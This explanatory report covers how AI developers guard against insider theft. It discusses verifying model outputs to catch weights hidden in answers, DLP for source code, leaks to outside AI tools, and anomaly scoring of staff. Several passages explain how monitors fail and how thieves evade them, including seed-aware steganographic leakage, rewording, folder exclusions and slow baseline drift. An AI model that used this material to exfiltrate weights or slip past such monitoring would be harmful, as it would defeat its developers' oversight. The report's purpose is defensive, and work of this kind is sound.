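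Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the verification server already has the complete answer and can examine all positions at once instead of producing tokens one by one. The server can also check just a random sample of answers. If one answer in 100 carries hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one such answer (0.99⁴⁶⁰ is about 0.01), although the server must still recognize it.

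The main difficulty is that legitimate answers don't always repeat exactly. Computers round numbers, and a busy system may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so the token probabilities vary slightly between runs. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the program picks. The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers diverged at about 5 percent of the points they compared. With a smaller model on their own machines, the figure was 0.2 percent.

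The system therefore scores each token by how plausibly rounding could explain it. It labels a token safe if rounding could easily explain it. If rounding is an unlikely explanation, the system labels the token suspicious when the model ranked it highly and dangerous when the model ranked it low.

### How well verification works

Rinberg and colleagues tested the 2025 system on four open models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. They calculated the most data that anyone could hide in tokens the system would accept, whatever the attacker's strategy. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, this maximum was less than 0.5 percent of what an attacker could send without verification.

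Verification would slow a theft at least 200-fold. If a company sends out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day, an attacker who could use all of it would need one day to steal a one-terabyte model. With verification, the attacker would need more than 200 days. This estimate assumes the weights are uncompressed. Compressing them 16-fold would cut 200 days to about 12 and a half.

The paper is inconsistent about the false-positive rate, which is below 1 percent in the abstract but 0.01 percent in the list of contributions. Both rates are per token, and an answer contains hundreds of tokens. If errors are independent, an answer of 280 tokens has about a 3 percent chance of at least one false flag at a rate of 0.01 percent, and a 94 percent chance at 1 percent. The researchers left each company to decide how many flags should trigger an alarm.

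Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that raises an alarm after a single dangerous token. Warr works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The rule raised a false alarm on at least 98 percent of sequences of 250 honest answers. It also missed every attack by a simulated attacker who didn't know the seeds. That attacker used only tokens that the model ranked highly, so the system labeled them suspicious but never dangerous.

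Their alternative combines weak evidence from many answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch that is hard to blame on rounding. It then keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose that 10 percent of honest answers contain such a mismatch. An answer with one might multiply the score by 5.5, and an answer without one would then halve it. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is:

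0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

The score therefore does not tend to grow while the traffic is honest. If mismatches become more common, it rises quickly. Four mismatches in a row would take it from 1 to about 915. The alarm goes off at 200, and a mathematical result from 1939 guarantees that honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that level, however long the monitoring lasts. The full method averages seven such scores. It also allows for a 1 in 200 chance that the initial measurement was wrong, which brings the limit on the chance of a false alarm to 1 percent.

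Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried this on four models with up to 32 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms and always caught the attacker who did not have the seeds, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model.

An attacker who knew the seeds was much harder to catch because they could imitate honest mismatches more closely. On two of the models, the method caught every simulated theft at the fastest leakage rate tested but missed some or all at the slowest. On the other two, it caught almost none within 250 answers. Honest answers from those two models contained more mismatches, so the extra ones caused by theft stood out less.

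The leaks that verification missed carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing one terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, or 17 trillion with 16-fold compression. Verification can therefore make stealing a whole model very slow even when it doesn't detect the thief, though small secrets could still get out.

These results may not carry over directly to a commercial service. The 1 percent limit on false alarms holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same as in the initial measurement, and a large developer changes them often. Many companies also speed up their models by having a smaller model draft tokens in advance. The 2025 paper explains how verification might handle this drafting but doesn't test it.

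In October 2026, Anthropic said it had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. It had called the project "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification", because it thinks there are several ways to reach high confidence without a formal proof. Anthropic hasn't said what method the prototype uses, how much traffic it checks, or how often it detects tampering or raises a false alarm.

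Verification also depends on people inside the company. The 2025 design assumes that the attacker can't change the logs, the seeds or the verification server, or predict which answers it will check. An outsider who has broken into one server may well lack that access, but an employee who maintains the system could have some of it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running several verification servers under independent teams, so that no one team could disable them all. Even then, verification covers only the model's answers, so it can't stop an employee from copying the weights file.

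## Stopping source code and research documents from leaving

Limiting network speed can make stealing model weights take weeks, but a source file takes only seconds to send, even on a slow connection. To keep code and documents inside, a company needs data loss prevention (DLP) software, which recognizes them as they leave. AI developers publish almost nothing about how they set up DLP, so most of the evidence comes from DLP vendors, academic tests and surveys of other industries.

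### Patterns, labels and exact copies

The simplest DLP rules look for patterns. Many access keys start with the same few characters and have a fixed length, so a short rule can find one in any file. Microsoft's DLP comes with more than 300 ready-made definitions, according to the security company Netwrix. They combine patterns with keyword lists and checksums, which are calculations that distinguish a valid card number from random digits. A developer can add its own keywords, such as the code name of an unreleased model. But a new training method has no fixed format, and a description of it may not contain any of the keywords.

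Detectors can also miss data that has a fixed format. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four detectors on 1,773 hand-checked documents. Of the documents containing a US Social Security number, the open-source tool Presidio found 97 percent, Google's DLP service 93 percent, Amazon's service 77 percent and Microsoft's Azure service 70 percent. The test covered personal data, not source code.

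A label is a tag such as "highly confidential" that a person or program attaches to a file. Microsoft's example is a rule that stops employees from copying a Word file with that label to a USB drive. Labels are quick to check, but they work only if they are correct, and text can lose its label when an employee copies it into a new file.

A company can also store a hash of each sensitive file, computed with the same kind of function that makes edits to a log detectable. DLP software calculates the hash of each outgoing file and compares it with the list. This finds exact copies, even if the thief has renamed them, but misses a copy in which even one character has been changed.

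### Matching fragments instead of whole files

Suppose a developer wants to protect this invented line of code, which sets how a model measures its errors during training:

`loss = mse + 0.2 * aux`

If a thief changes 0.2 to 0.3 in a line, the hash of the whole line might change from a41c to 7f09, so a search for exact copies would find nothing.

*Winnowing*, a 2003 paper by Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken on detecting copied documents, describes a method that still recognizes the copy after the edit. The software first removes the spaces from the line, which leaves 16 characters. It then cuts these into overlapping pieces of five characters and calculates a hash for each piece. To save storage, it keeps only the lowest hash in every run of four consecutive hashes. The hashes in this table are invented.

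| Original piece | Hash | Edited piece | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| `loss=` | 62 | `loss=` | 62 |
| `oss=m` | 35 | `oss=m` | 35 |
| `ss=ms` | 81 | `ss=ms` | 81 |
| `s=mse` | 14 (kept) | `s=mse` | 14 (kept) |
| `=mse+` | 77 | `=mse+` | 77 |
| `mse+0` | 49 | `mse+0` | 49 (kept) |
| `se+0.` | 90 | `se+0.` | 90 |
| `e+0.2` | 23 (kept) | `e+0.3` | 85 |
| `+0.2*` | 58 | `+0.3*` | 31 (kept) |
| `0.2*a` | 71 | `0.3*a` | 96 |
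| `.2*au` | 40 (kept) | `.3*au` | 52 |
| `2*aux` | 66 | `3*aux` | 19 (kept) |

The edit changes only the five pieces that contain the new digit. Both versions keep the hash 14, so the software reports a match.

If each piece has k characters and the software keeps the lowest of every w consecutive hashes, two texts that share at least k + w − 1 characters in a row will always share a kept hash. Here that minimum is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 characters, and the two lines share their first 11, so they had to match. *FindMyText* (2026) applies the same method to words, so pieces of five words and runs of four hashes would catch any shared passage of at least eight words.

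Five characters would be too short in practice, because `loss=` appears in many training programs. A company would choose pieces longer than the common phrases of the language. For code, the software can also remove comments and replace every variable name with the same letter, so that renaming variables doesn't hide a copy.

A service called MOSS uses this method to check students' programming assignments for plagiarism. The paper reports that its false positives "appear to be non-existent" and that the few reported misses came from bugs or user error, though this is the developers' own account. A match shows that someone copied the code, which is weaker evidence of wrongdoing at a company than in a class because engineers routinely copy code for legitimate reasons.

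Commercial products may also be more limited than the method they resemble. Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting* describes a feature for standard forms, such as a patent template. The customer sets how much of the text must match, from 30 to 90 percent. Lower settings produce more false alarms, and higher ones miss more edited copies. The feature skips files over 4 megabytes and allows about 100 fingerprints per organization, so it might suit patent applications but not a repository with thousands of source files.

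### Recognizing new material and tracking where files came from

Fingerprints work only for material that the company has registered, which is a problem for a research lab that produces new code every hour. A trained classifier can recognize material it has never processed before. Microsoft's *Learn about trainable classifiers* explains how a customer can build one by supplying examples that belong to a category and examples that don't, then correcting the classifier's mistakes.

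Microsoft also supplies a ready-made classifier for source code, which it says detects whether a document contains "any programming code" in 23 languages. The classifier can therefore find code pasted into a Word file, but it can't tell a secret training program from a public one.

The published accuracy figures for detecting source code come from vendors. Netskope's *The Importance of a Machine Learning-Based Source Code Classifier* reports that the company's own product has a 99 percent detection rate and 92 percent fewer false positives than another model. Its false positive rate could be 0.8 percent against the other model's 10 percent, or 0.08 percent against 1 percent, and reviewers would see ten times as many false alerts in the first case. Microsoft's *Protecting your organization’s Source Code and Product Development Files* gives no accuracy figures.

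*Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) independently tested how well six models identify sensitive documents, using 16,000 leaked US diplomatic cables that officials had labeled by classification level when they wrote them. The most accurate model detected 87 percent of the sensitive cables, and 92 percent of the cables it flagged were sensitive. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, a company whose staff send 10,000 harmless documents a day would get about 800 false alarms a day.

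Many of the cables had classification marks in the text, such as "(S)" for secret at the start of a paragraph. A simple model scored 99 percent accuracy with the marks and 86 percent without them. Earlier studies, including one on DLP, didn't describe removing such marks, so their better results may be inflated. A developer that trains a classifier on its own documents could also leave such marks in. If every secret memo has "confidential" in the footer, the classifier may learn to look for the footer, which a thief can delete.

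Another approach is to track where a file came from. Software on the laptop records when an engineer downloads a file from a sensitive repository, then follows the file as the engineer renames, copies or compresses it. When someone copies a file to a USB drive, Microsoft's endpoint software logs the file's previous name, its location, its hashes and the drive's serial number. Records like these can link an encrypted archive to a repository without the software having to read the archive's contents.

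Origin tracking can fail when someone copies text instead of a file. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* explains that the software checks text pasted into a browser without considering how sensitive the source file is. An algorithmic secret can fit in a couple of lines, which might therefore pass even if they come from a document that no one is allowed to upload. No one seems to have independently measured how often origin tracking loses track of a file.

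### Where files leave, and how firmly to respond

The table below lists the main ways code and documents can leave a laptop. The last column gives plausible starting settings for an AI developer, not any company's actual settings.

| Way out | What DLP can check | Typical gap | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable drive | File, drive and user | A computer without the software | Block, with rare exceptions |
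| Browser upload | File and website | An unsupported browser | Block for registered code |
| Email | Text, attachments and recipients | An encrypted attachment | Warn, or ask for a reason |
| Clipboard | Copied text and receiving program | A short passage | Log |
| Printing | Document and printer | What happens to the paper | Log, or ask for a reason |
| Personal cloud account | File and, in some products, the account | A personal account with the company's own provider | Block |
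| Outside code repository | Address and files | A transfer by a command-line tool | Block unless approved |
| Outside AI tool | Pasted text and uploaded files | A coding agent that sends files itself | Block for registered code, otherwise warn |

Logging is a good way to try out a new rule, although it doesn't stop files from leaving. A company can log matches for a few weeks, count how many are harmless and fix the rule before it interrupts anyone's work.

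A warning may be enough to stop careless staff, who cause many of the losses. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study that pools incidents from almost 100 contributors, found that convenience was a motive in 60 percent of breaches in which insiders misused their access, and money in 33 percent. In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home.

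Asking employees for a reason creates a record that an investigator can check later, for example with the customer who supposedly needed the file. But a thief can invent a plausible reason, just as they can when requesting access to weights.

Blocking is the only response that prevents the loss, but every false alarm stops someone's work. It makes the most sense when both the content and the destination are clear, for example when a file matches registered training code and is going to a personal account.

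A setting may also fail to work as intended. In April 2026 a Microsoft customer reported that uploads of labeled documents went through without a block or a request for a reason, although the company had configured both (Jain, 2026, *DLP Endpoint Policy “Block with override” not enforcing restriction*). This is only one company's experience, and the cause may have been a configuration mistake.

Coverage can also vary by file type and operating system. Microsoft's guide to its endpoint software lists C, C++ and Java among the file types it monitors, but not Python, the main language of AI research. The guide also doesn't list any control over pasting into browsers on Macs. Microsoft's source-code classifier supports more than 70 file extensions, but an AI developer should still test coverage with real Python files on the laptops its researchers use.

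### Why engineers trigger so many alarms

Data loss prevention (DLP) was developed around data that most employees rarely need to send outside the company, such as customers' card numbers. But in a single morning, an engineer may post a fix to an open-source project, send a code sample to a chip supplier and paste an error message into a public bug report.

Suppose 500 engineers each send code outside the company 20 times a day. A classifier that detects code with 99 percent accuracy would flag 9,900 of the 10,000 transfers. Nearly all of those alerts would be useless for finding theft, even though they correctly identified code.

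Administrators usually deal with excessive alerts by making exceptions. If a program that builds software triggers 1,000 alerts a day from one folder, for example, an administrator may exclude the folder. But Microsoft confirms that its software then stops monitoring the folder completely, even if the company has set it to log everything. An engineer who knows about the exclusion could move a file there before copying it to a drive.

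Other exceptions follow, also for good reasons. The legal department needs to send patent drafts to outside lawyers, and a research team needs to share code with a university. Each request is easy to approve, but nobody has much reason to ask for an exception to end. After a few years, the company may have hundreds of exceptions and no one who remembers what they all allow.

Exceptions to rules that block transfers, like exceptions to network limits, should each have an owner and an end date. The company can keep logging the transfers that an exception allows. It can also reduce the need for exceptions, for example by fingerprinting the open-source code its engineers use and ignoring matches with it, so that an alert is more likely to involve the company's own work.

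### Content that DLP can't recognize

Encryption defeats every method that reads a file's contents. Microsoft's fingerprinting, for instance, doesn't work on password-protected files. A company can block any encrypted archive that its software can't trace to a harmless source, though some engineers have legitimate uses for encrypted archives.

Rewording is harder to stop. A thief can ask an AI model to translate a Python program into another language and rename everything. The result does the same job but may share no run of eight characters with the original except in common phrases. A classifier would probably still recognize it as code but not connect it to the stolen program.

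Data loss prevention (DLP) software misses text in images unless it can convert pictures into words. It also can't detect an employee photographing the screen or memorizing a method, because neither leaves a trace in the laptop's logs. Employees who can open company documents on their own devices can also copy them there without passing through any of the controls in the table. A developer can require company devices for sensitive work, or keep the most valuable code on remote machines that don't allow downloads.

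Schleimer and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that people have to see unencrypted material to use it, so in many settings the most a company can hope for is to detect copying efficiently. DLP software is therefore likely to catch careless staff and hurried thieves more often than a patient researcher who knows what it looks for.

### Pasting code into outside AI tools

In 2023 Samsung employees pasted semiconductor source code into ChatGPT to get help with their work, and the company banned generative AI tools for its staff. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that productive use of an AI tool and deliberate removal of data now happen through the same interface.

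For its 2026 report, Verizon examined 858,440 data loss prevention (DLP) alerts involving outside AI tools, the largest recent set of such records. Source code was the most common kind of data by a large margin. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2 percent of the alerts, or about 27,000. These counts cover only companies that use DLP, and only material the software recognized. Code is easier to recognize than a research idea, which may explain part of the gap.

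Verizon also found that 45 percent of employees regularly used AI on work devices, up from 15 percent a year earlier. This figure includes anyone who opened an AI service at least once every 15 days, with or without approval, although Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), calls the use "unapproved." A better sign of weak control is that 67 percent of users reached AI services through accounts that didn't belong to the company.

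Cyberhaven, which sells data protection software, analyzed activity records from 7 million workers and classed 34.8 percent of the data they sent to AI tools as sensitive by its own definition. The figure isn't comparable with Verizon's 3.2 percent, which is a share of alerts about suspected violations.

Surveys can reveal behavior that the software misses, if people answer honestly. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44 percent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used it. The question about rules covered more than confidential data, so the 44 percent figure doesn't measure how many people leak secrets.

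IBM's yearly study of data breaches suggests that the problem is growing. Incidents involving employees' use of unapproved AI rose from 20 percent in 2025 to 43 percent in 2026, according to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson. IBM studies only organizations that have had a breach, so the rates for companies in general are probably lower.

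Some employees don't know what they may share. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of critical infrastructure organizations, one participant had found "a huge volume of documents being uploaded into ChatGPT" in the company's logs. Many participants said staff didn't know what counted as sensitive or weren't sure which tools they could use.

Offering an approved AI tool helps, but sensitive data can leak through that tool too. BlackFog, another security vendor, commissioned a survey of 400 security decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 employees. Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, reports that 47 percent had had sensitive data exposed through AI tools. Among organizations with an incident, 77 percent said an approved tool was involved. BlackFog sells protection against such losses, and the answers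 depend on what each respondent considered an exposure.

None of these figures is specific to AI developers. Their staff can use the company's own models, so they have less reason to paste code into outside ones, but when they do use an outside model, the provider may be a direct competitor. Coding agents can also read a whole repository and send parts of it to the provider without anyone pasting or uploading a file. An AI developer therefore has to control which agents can run on its machines and which services they can contact, as well as what people type into a browser.

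## Scoring unusual behavior with statistics and machine learning

Behavioral analytics scores departures from normal activity, so it can detect behavior that data loss prevention may miss. Data loss prevention depends on recognizing a file or its destination. For example, it may miss an engineer who spends a week reading the code of a project they have never worked on, because they may have permission to open every file and may not send the code anywhere.

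Most published results come from a single synthetic dataset. The best evidence comes from a field test at an unnamed company and an evaluation at Google.

### Building a score

A company first chooses features, the quantities that the software will measure. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes tests of PRODIGAL, a research system, on real staff records. PRODIGAL had more than 100 features, including files copied to removable drives, print jobs, and the ratio of web uploads to downloads. Ratios are useful because some people do more of everything, which raises their counts but not necessarily their ratios.

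Features that look useless alone can matter in combination. When the researchers removed the 29 features that varied least, one detector's AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious day above a randomly chosen innocent one.

The next step is a personal baseline. The usual measure of distance from it is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's value, μ is the person's average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the value normally varies. Suppose an engineer opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 15, and opens 190 today. The score is (190 − 40) / 15 = 10, which would put the engineer near the top of almost any list.

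But suppose the engineer is on call this week and an important service has failed. Colleagues on the same duty open an average of 150 files a day, with a standard deviation of 40. Compared with them, the engineer's 190 files give a score of (190 − 150) / 40 = 1, which is not unusual for a busy day. The software can make this comparison only if it has the duty roster. In *Validating an insider threat detection system*, Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues ran into this problem at a technology company whose file logs didn't record anyone's role.

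Comparing an engineer with a peer group can also hide a theft. If 40 of the 190 files have nothing to do with the failed service, the engineer still scores 1. The number of files from unrelated projects would be a better feature here than the total number of files.

A person opens few files on most days and an enormous number on a few, so a z-score of 10 is less improbable than it would be if the counts followed a bell curve. PRODIGAL's researchers also tried percentiles, which rank today against the person's other days. But days with 190 and 19,000 files get nearly the same percentile if both are far above the rest.

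The software then combines the signals. Averaging them can let a thief dilute a few alarming actions with a lot of harmless work. Adding them up can count the same action several times, since one download can raise the counts of files, bytes and late-night activity.

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's system, which groups similar actions and adds up only the highest score from each group. For example, three visits to similar chip documents might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and two visits to payroll pages might score 0.6 and 0.5. The plain sum is 3.6, but the grouped score is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. Twenty more visits to the same chip documents would barely change the grouped score.

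Old data should count for less as a person's work changes. A simple method updates the average each day:

new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × today's value

With these weights, a day's influence halves after about 14 working days. The engineer's 190-file day would raise the average from 40 to 47.5.

Finally, the software ranks people, days or sessions, and analysts start at the top. Ranking single sessions works well for catching a sudden theft, while ranking people over a week or a month can combine several smaller signs. Google's researchers ranked people by their past seven days and skipped anyone an analyst had already checked that week. Without this rule, the same people kept returning to the top, and the system found fewer attackers at every staffing level the researchers tried.

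### The main kinds of model

A z-score treats each feature separately, but machine learning can detect unusual combinations, such as a normal number of downloads made at night by someone who rarely downloads then. The table compares the main families of methods.

| Family | What it does | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | Finds days or people far from the rest | Plenty of mostly innocent history | Rare but harmless work also scores high |
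| Sequence models | Score events that are unlikely to follow earlier ones | Complete logs in the right order | Gaps and clock errors break the sequence |
| Graph models | Look for unusual links between people, files and machines | Stable identifiers, and ideally data on teams | New people and files have few links |
| Supervised classifiers | Learn to separate known thefts from normal work | Many labeled examples of theft | May miss a new method of theft |

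Isolation forest, a widely used outlier detector, repeatedly divides the data at random points, and an unusual day tends to end up alone after only a few divisions. A sequence model might give a high score to a search for weights followed by a bulk copy and then a new archive, even if each action is common on its own.

*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies of insider detection and concluded that the choice of features affects results more than the complexity of the model. Classifiers built from many decision trees often did about as well as neural networks and needed much less computing.

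The biggest obstacle to supervised learning is the shortage of real thefts to train on. Facade needs no examples of theft because it creates its own suspicious records by swapping documents between employees. If Alice opened a chip plan and Bob opened an advertising report, the false records show each of them opening the other's document. Facade then trains a model to tell the real records from the false ones.

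For each access, Facade compares the person's working circle with the people who have opened that resource before. It takes the circle from meetings, code reviews, managers and cost centers. In theory, this training teaches the model to rank accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(access | person's working circle) / P(access)

Suppose a chip plan accounts for one in 10,000 accesses across the company but one in 500 among chip designers. Its lift for a designer, the group's rate divided by the company's, is 20. If the plan accounts for one in a million accesses among advertising engineers, its lift for them is 0.01, and an advertising engineer who opens it gets a high suspicion score. Opening a file that few people use isn't enough on its own to produce a high score.

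### The CERT dataset

Companies rarely share records of their staff, so most researchers use the CERT Insider Threat Dataset. Carnegie Mellon University and the company ExactData made it for ADAMS, a program on anomaly detection run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The dataset simulates the logs of a large organization over about 500 days, covering sign-ins, files, removable drives, email and web browsing.

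Glasser and Lindauer (2013) describe in *Bridging the Gap* how they built the simulation. They gave each simulated employee colleagues, equipment, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, and linked these to behavior. In one scenario, layoffs reduce an employee's job satisfaction, and the employee becomes less punctual and then uploads company documents to Dropbox. Counterintelligence experts helped write the scenarios, and the simulation's developers added each one by hand.

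The releases differ greatly in how many insiders they contain.

| Release | Users | Malicious users | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 5% |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 0.1% |

If thieves were as common as in release 4.2, a company with 5,000 employees would have 350 of them. Jurišić and Tomičić found that nearly half of the studies they reviewed used this release and fewer than a quarter used 6.2. Release 6.2 is more realistic in this respect, but it has only five insiders, so finding or missing one changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

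CERT's simulated innocent users are a bigger problem than its malicious ones. Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so they chose, ad hoc, most of the settings for normal behavior. The resulting data was much cleaner than the real records the ADAMS program later used. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real employees are far more varied and unpredictable, so a detector tested on CERT may produce many more false alarms at a large company.

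Glasser and Lindauer acknowledged that their data can be used to test whether software finds the people who use USB drives most, but not whether those people are more likely to be thieves, because the simulation's developers decided that themselves.

The dataset is also old. Flynt (2026) points out in *OrgForge-IT* that it has no chat threads, code-review descriptions or logs from a central sign-in service, all of which an AI developer would have.

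### What recent scores mean

Studies often report an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. *Dataset and Source Code*, a web page by the developers of the newer synthetic dataset ChimeraLog, reports that existing detectors average 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on ChimeraLog. AI agents play the employees in ChimeraLog, so it isn't real data either, but the drop shows how much a score depends on the simulation. The best F1 score Flynt found on release 6.2 of CERT was 0.894, from a fine-tuned language model.

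Some reported measures, such as accuracy, are even less informative. Flynt cites an accuracy of 96.6 percent for the model in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025), which learns only from normal behavior. But fewer than one in 4,000 events in release 4.2 are malicious, so a program that flagged nothing would be more than 99.9 percent accurate.

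A score also depends on how the researchers separate training data from test data. If an insider copies files every day for three weeks, a random split might put Tuesday's copying in the training data and Wednesday's in the test data. The model could then score well by recognizing a theft it had already seen in training. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), which covers a related kind of security software, warns that random splits also hide changes in behavior that a detector in use would have to handle.

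Testing on a later period is closer to real use. *Insight-LLM* (2025) and *RMSL* (2025) both train on data from 2010 and test on data from the first half of 2011. But the same employees appear in both periods, so neither split measures how well the model would work on people it has no history for. A stricter test would use later dates and also exclude some employees from the training data.

*MambaITD* (2025) uses 80 percent of daily sessions for training and 20 percent for testing, but doesn't specify whether the two sets cover different dates or different people. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) splits release 5.2 by date. For release 6.2, it first narrows the insiders' data to the months in which they were active, then divides the data 70 to 30. A company couldn't narrow its data this way, because it doesn't know in advance when a theft will happen.

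*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) reports an F1 score 11.4 points above that of an earlier language-model system on release 5.2. The researchers tested only the 99 malicious users, using short stretches of activity around each person's largest burst of malicious behavior. About 46 percent of these stretches were malicious. The comparison between the two systems may be fair, but the researchers acknowledge that the precision and F1 scores reflect this mix of activity, not the full dataset.

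Jurišić and Tomičić found that studies rarely report what a security team most needs to know, such as how many alerts an analyst must check to find one insider and how long detection takes.

### The PRODIGAL field test

Also as part of ADAMS, Senator and colleagues received the activity records of about 5,500 people at a real company, which they couldn't name. These records were much better than data on simulated employees. Monitoring software on each computer had logged sign-ins, files, emails, messages, printing and web use, about 1,000 actions per person per day. The company replaced names with codes.

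A separate team led by CERT, Carnegie Mellon's security center, then added malicious activity to some of these real people's records. In the main scenario, three employees conspired to steal company secrets and start a rival firm. The added activity covered 13 people and 98 "user-days" (one person's activity on one day) in September 2012, and 6 people and 44 user-days in October. PRODIGAL's researchers learned which records were fake only after submitting their rankings.

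They ran 484 experiments over the two months. The table gives the results of four detectors for September, which had 98 malicious days among more than 100,000.

| Detector | AUC | Found in top 50 | Found in top 500 | Found in top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using each person's own history | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Classifier comparing everyone on the same day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
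| Unusual file activity | 0.881 | 0 | 17 | 54 |
| Pattern for a leader recruiting others to steal | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The detector with the highest AUC found only 3 malicious days in its top 500, while the one with the lowest AUC found 43. AUC measures the whole ranking, but analysts only reach the top of it, so AUC is a poor way to choose a system. Senator and colleagues concluded that comparing people with their own history worked best, but for an analyst with time to check 500 days, comparing people with each other on the same day would have been much more useful that month.

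The pattern detector did well because the researchers had, without knowing it, designed it for a crime very similar to the one the other team used. It ignored 33 of the 98 malicious days because they didn't fit its assumptions.

Results also changed from month to month. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014) extended the test to eight months and 13 kinds of scenario, and different detectors did best in different months. A company can't know which detector will suit the next theft, so the researchers combined the scores of detectors that tended to disagree. The combined ranking had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.90 and came within 10 percent of the best detector every month.

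The results at the top of the ranking were more encouraging. October's scenario had two teams of three thieves. With the best detector, an analyst working down a list of about 150,000 user-days would have reached the first malicious day of one team at position 13 and of the other at position 17. But the researchers could tell which detector was best only after they had the answers.

*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports on 16 months of data to which 54 incidents had been added. The researchers couldn't calculate true precision or a true false-positive rate because no one had checked whether any of the 5,500 real employees were stealing, so someone ranked as highly suspicious but presumed innocent might have been a real thief.

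The thefts were invented, though the background data was real. Each also had to fit within a calendar month. According to CERT, about a third of known insider cases last longer than a month, so PRODIGAL's results are weak evidence about slower thefts.

### Tests with a real insider and with Google staff

Agrafiotis and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran their software on anonymized logs from a multinational technology company with 16,000 employees. The company had caught an insider, who admitted the offense, and the logs came from the period of that case. The company kept the logs on its own machines and gave the researchers only summary figures, plus the types and dates of the alerts about the insider.

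The logs contained more than 750,000 entries a day, too many for the available hardware, so the researchers used only the 44,000 from signed-in users. Using a real insider makes the test more realistic, but one case isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. The researchers also had to assume that everyone else was innocent.

Google's test of Facade is the most relevant to AI developers. Google has more than 100,000 employees and has used the system since 2018. Fifteen employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. One group looked for AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. The others looked for information on an unreleased device, a media platform or security research. The volunteers used their ordinary accounts and chose their own methods, but they didn't take any data out of the company.

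Kantchelian and colleagues trained the model on a year of records ending 90 days before the exercise, so the training and test periods did not overlap. Facade then ranked everyone in the company each day. If analysts had checked the top ten people each day, they would have reached three or four of the 15 attackers, a detection rate of 20 to 27 percent. This rate assumes that an analyst who checks an attacker always recognizes the attack.

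That is impressive for ten checks a day at a company of this size, but most of the attackers went undetected. Checking single events would have taken far more work. Analysts would have needed to examine one event in 10,000, or roughly 2,700 a day at about 10 billion events a year, to find attacks on three of the four targets.

The volunteers' instructions also suited Facade, which looks for people who stray outside their usual work. Kantchelian and colleagues say it can't detect misuse of files that are directly relevant to someone's job, such as the weights of a model that a researcher trains every day, so Google relies on other defenses for such cases. Facade also doesn't cover AI agents, which have no meetings or managers that could be used to identify their peers.

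### New jobs, deadlines and slow change

An engineer who moves from the advertising team to model training will open hundreds of unfamiliar files in the first week. A personal baseline from the old job makes all of this activity look suspicious. The software can use the new team's baseline until the engineer has built up some history there, provided the personnel system records the move promptly.

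Facade handles transfers without retraining because it updates its information about each person's colleagues and role every day. Its results near the top of the ranking were about as good with a model trained a year earlier, despite the reorganizations at Google in between.

Deadlines can change the behavior of a whole team. Suppose that people preparing a model release open an average of about 115 files each a day, with a standard deviation of 20. An engineer who opens 120 files that day, against a usual 40, scores 5.3 against their own baseline but only 0.25 against the team's.

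Facade goes further and removes a suspicious event if enough people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time. For requests to internal websites and services, this cut the number of false alarms at the top of the ranking more than 20-fold. This step rests on the assumption that several people are much harder to corrupt than one. Thieves working together, like the three in PRODIGAL's scenario, might therefore pass for a team on a shared project.

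Slow change is harder to deal with because fading, which keeps a baseline up to date, also helps a patient thief. Suppose the engineer who usually opens 40 files a day raises that number by one each working day, reaching 190 after 150 days. With the daily update described earlier, the average never falls more than 20 files behind. If the standard deviation stays at 15, the engineer's score never rises above 1.4, whereas the same 190 files scored 10 when they came all at once.

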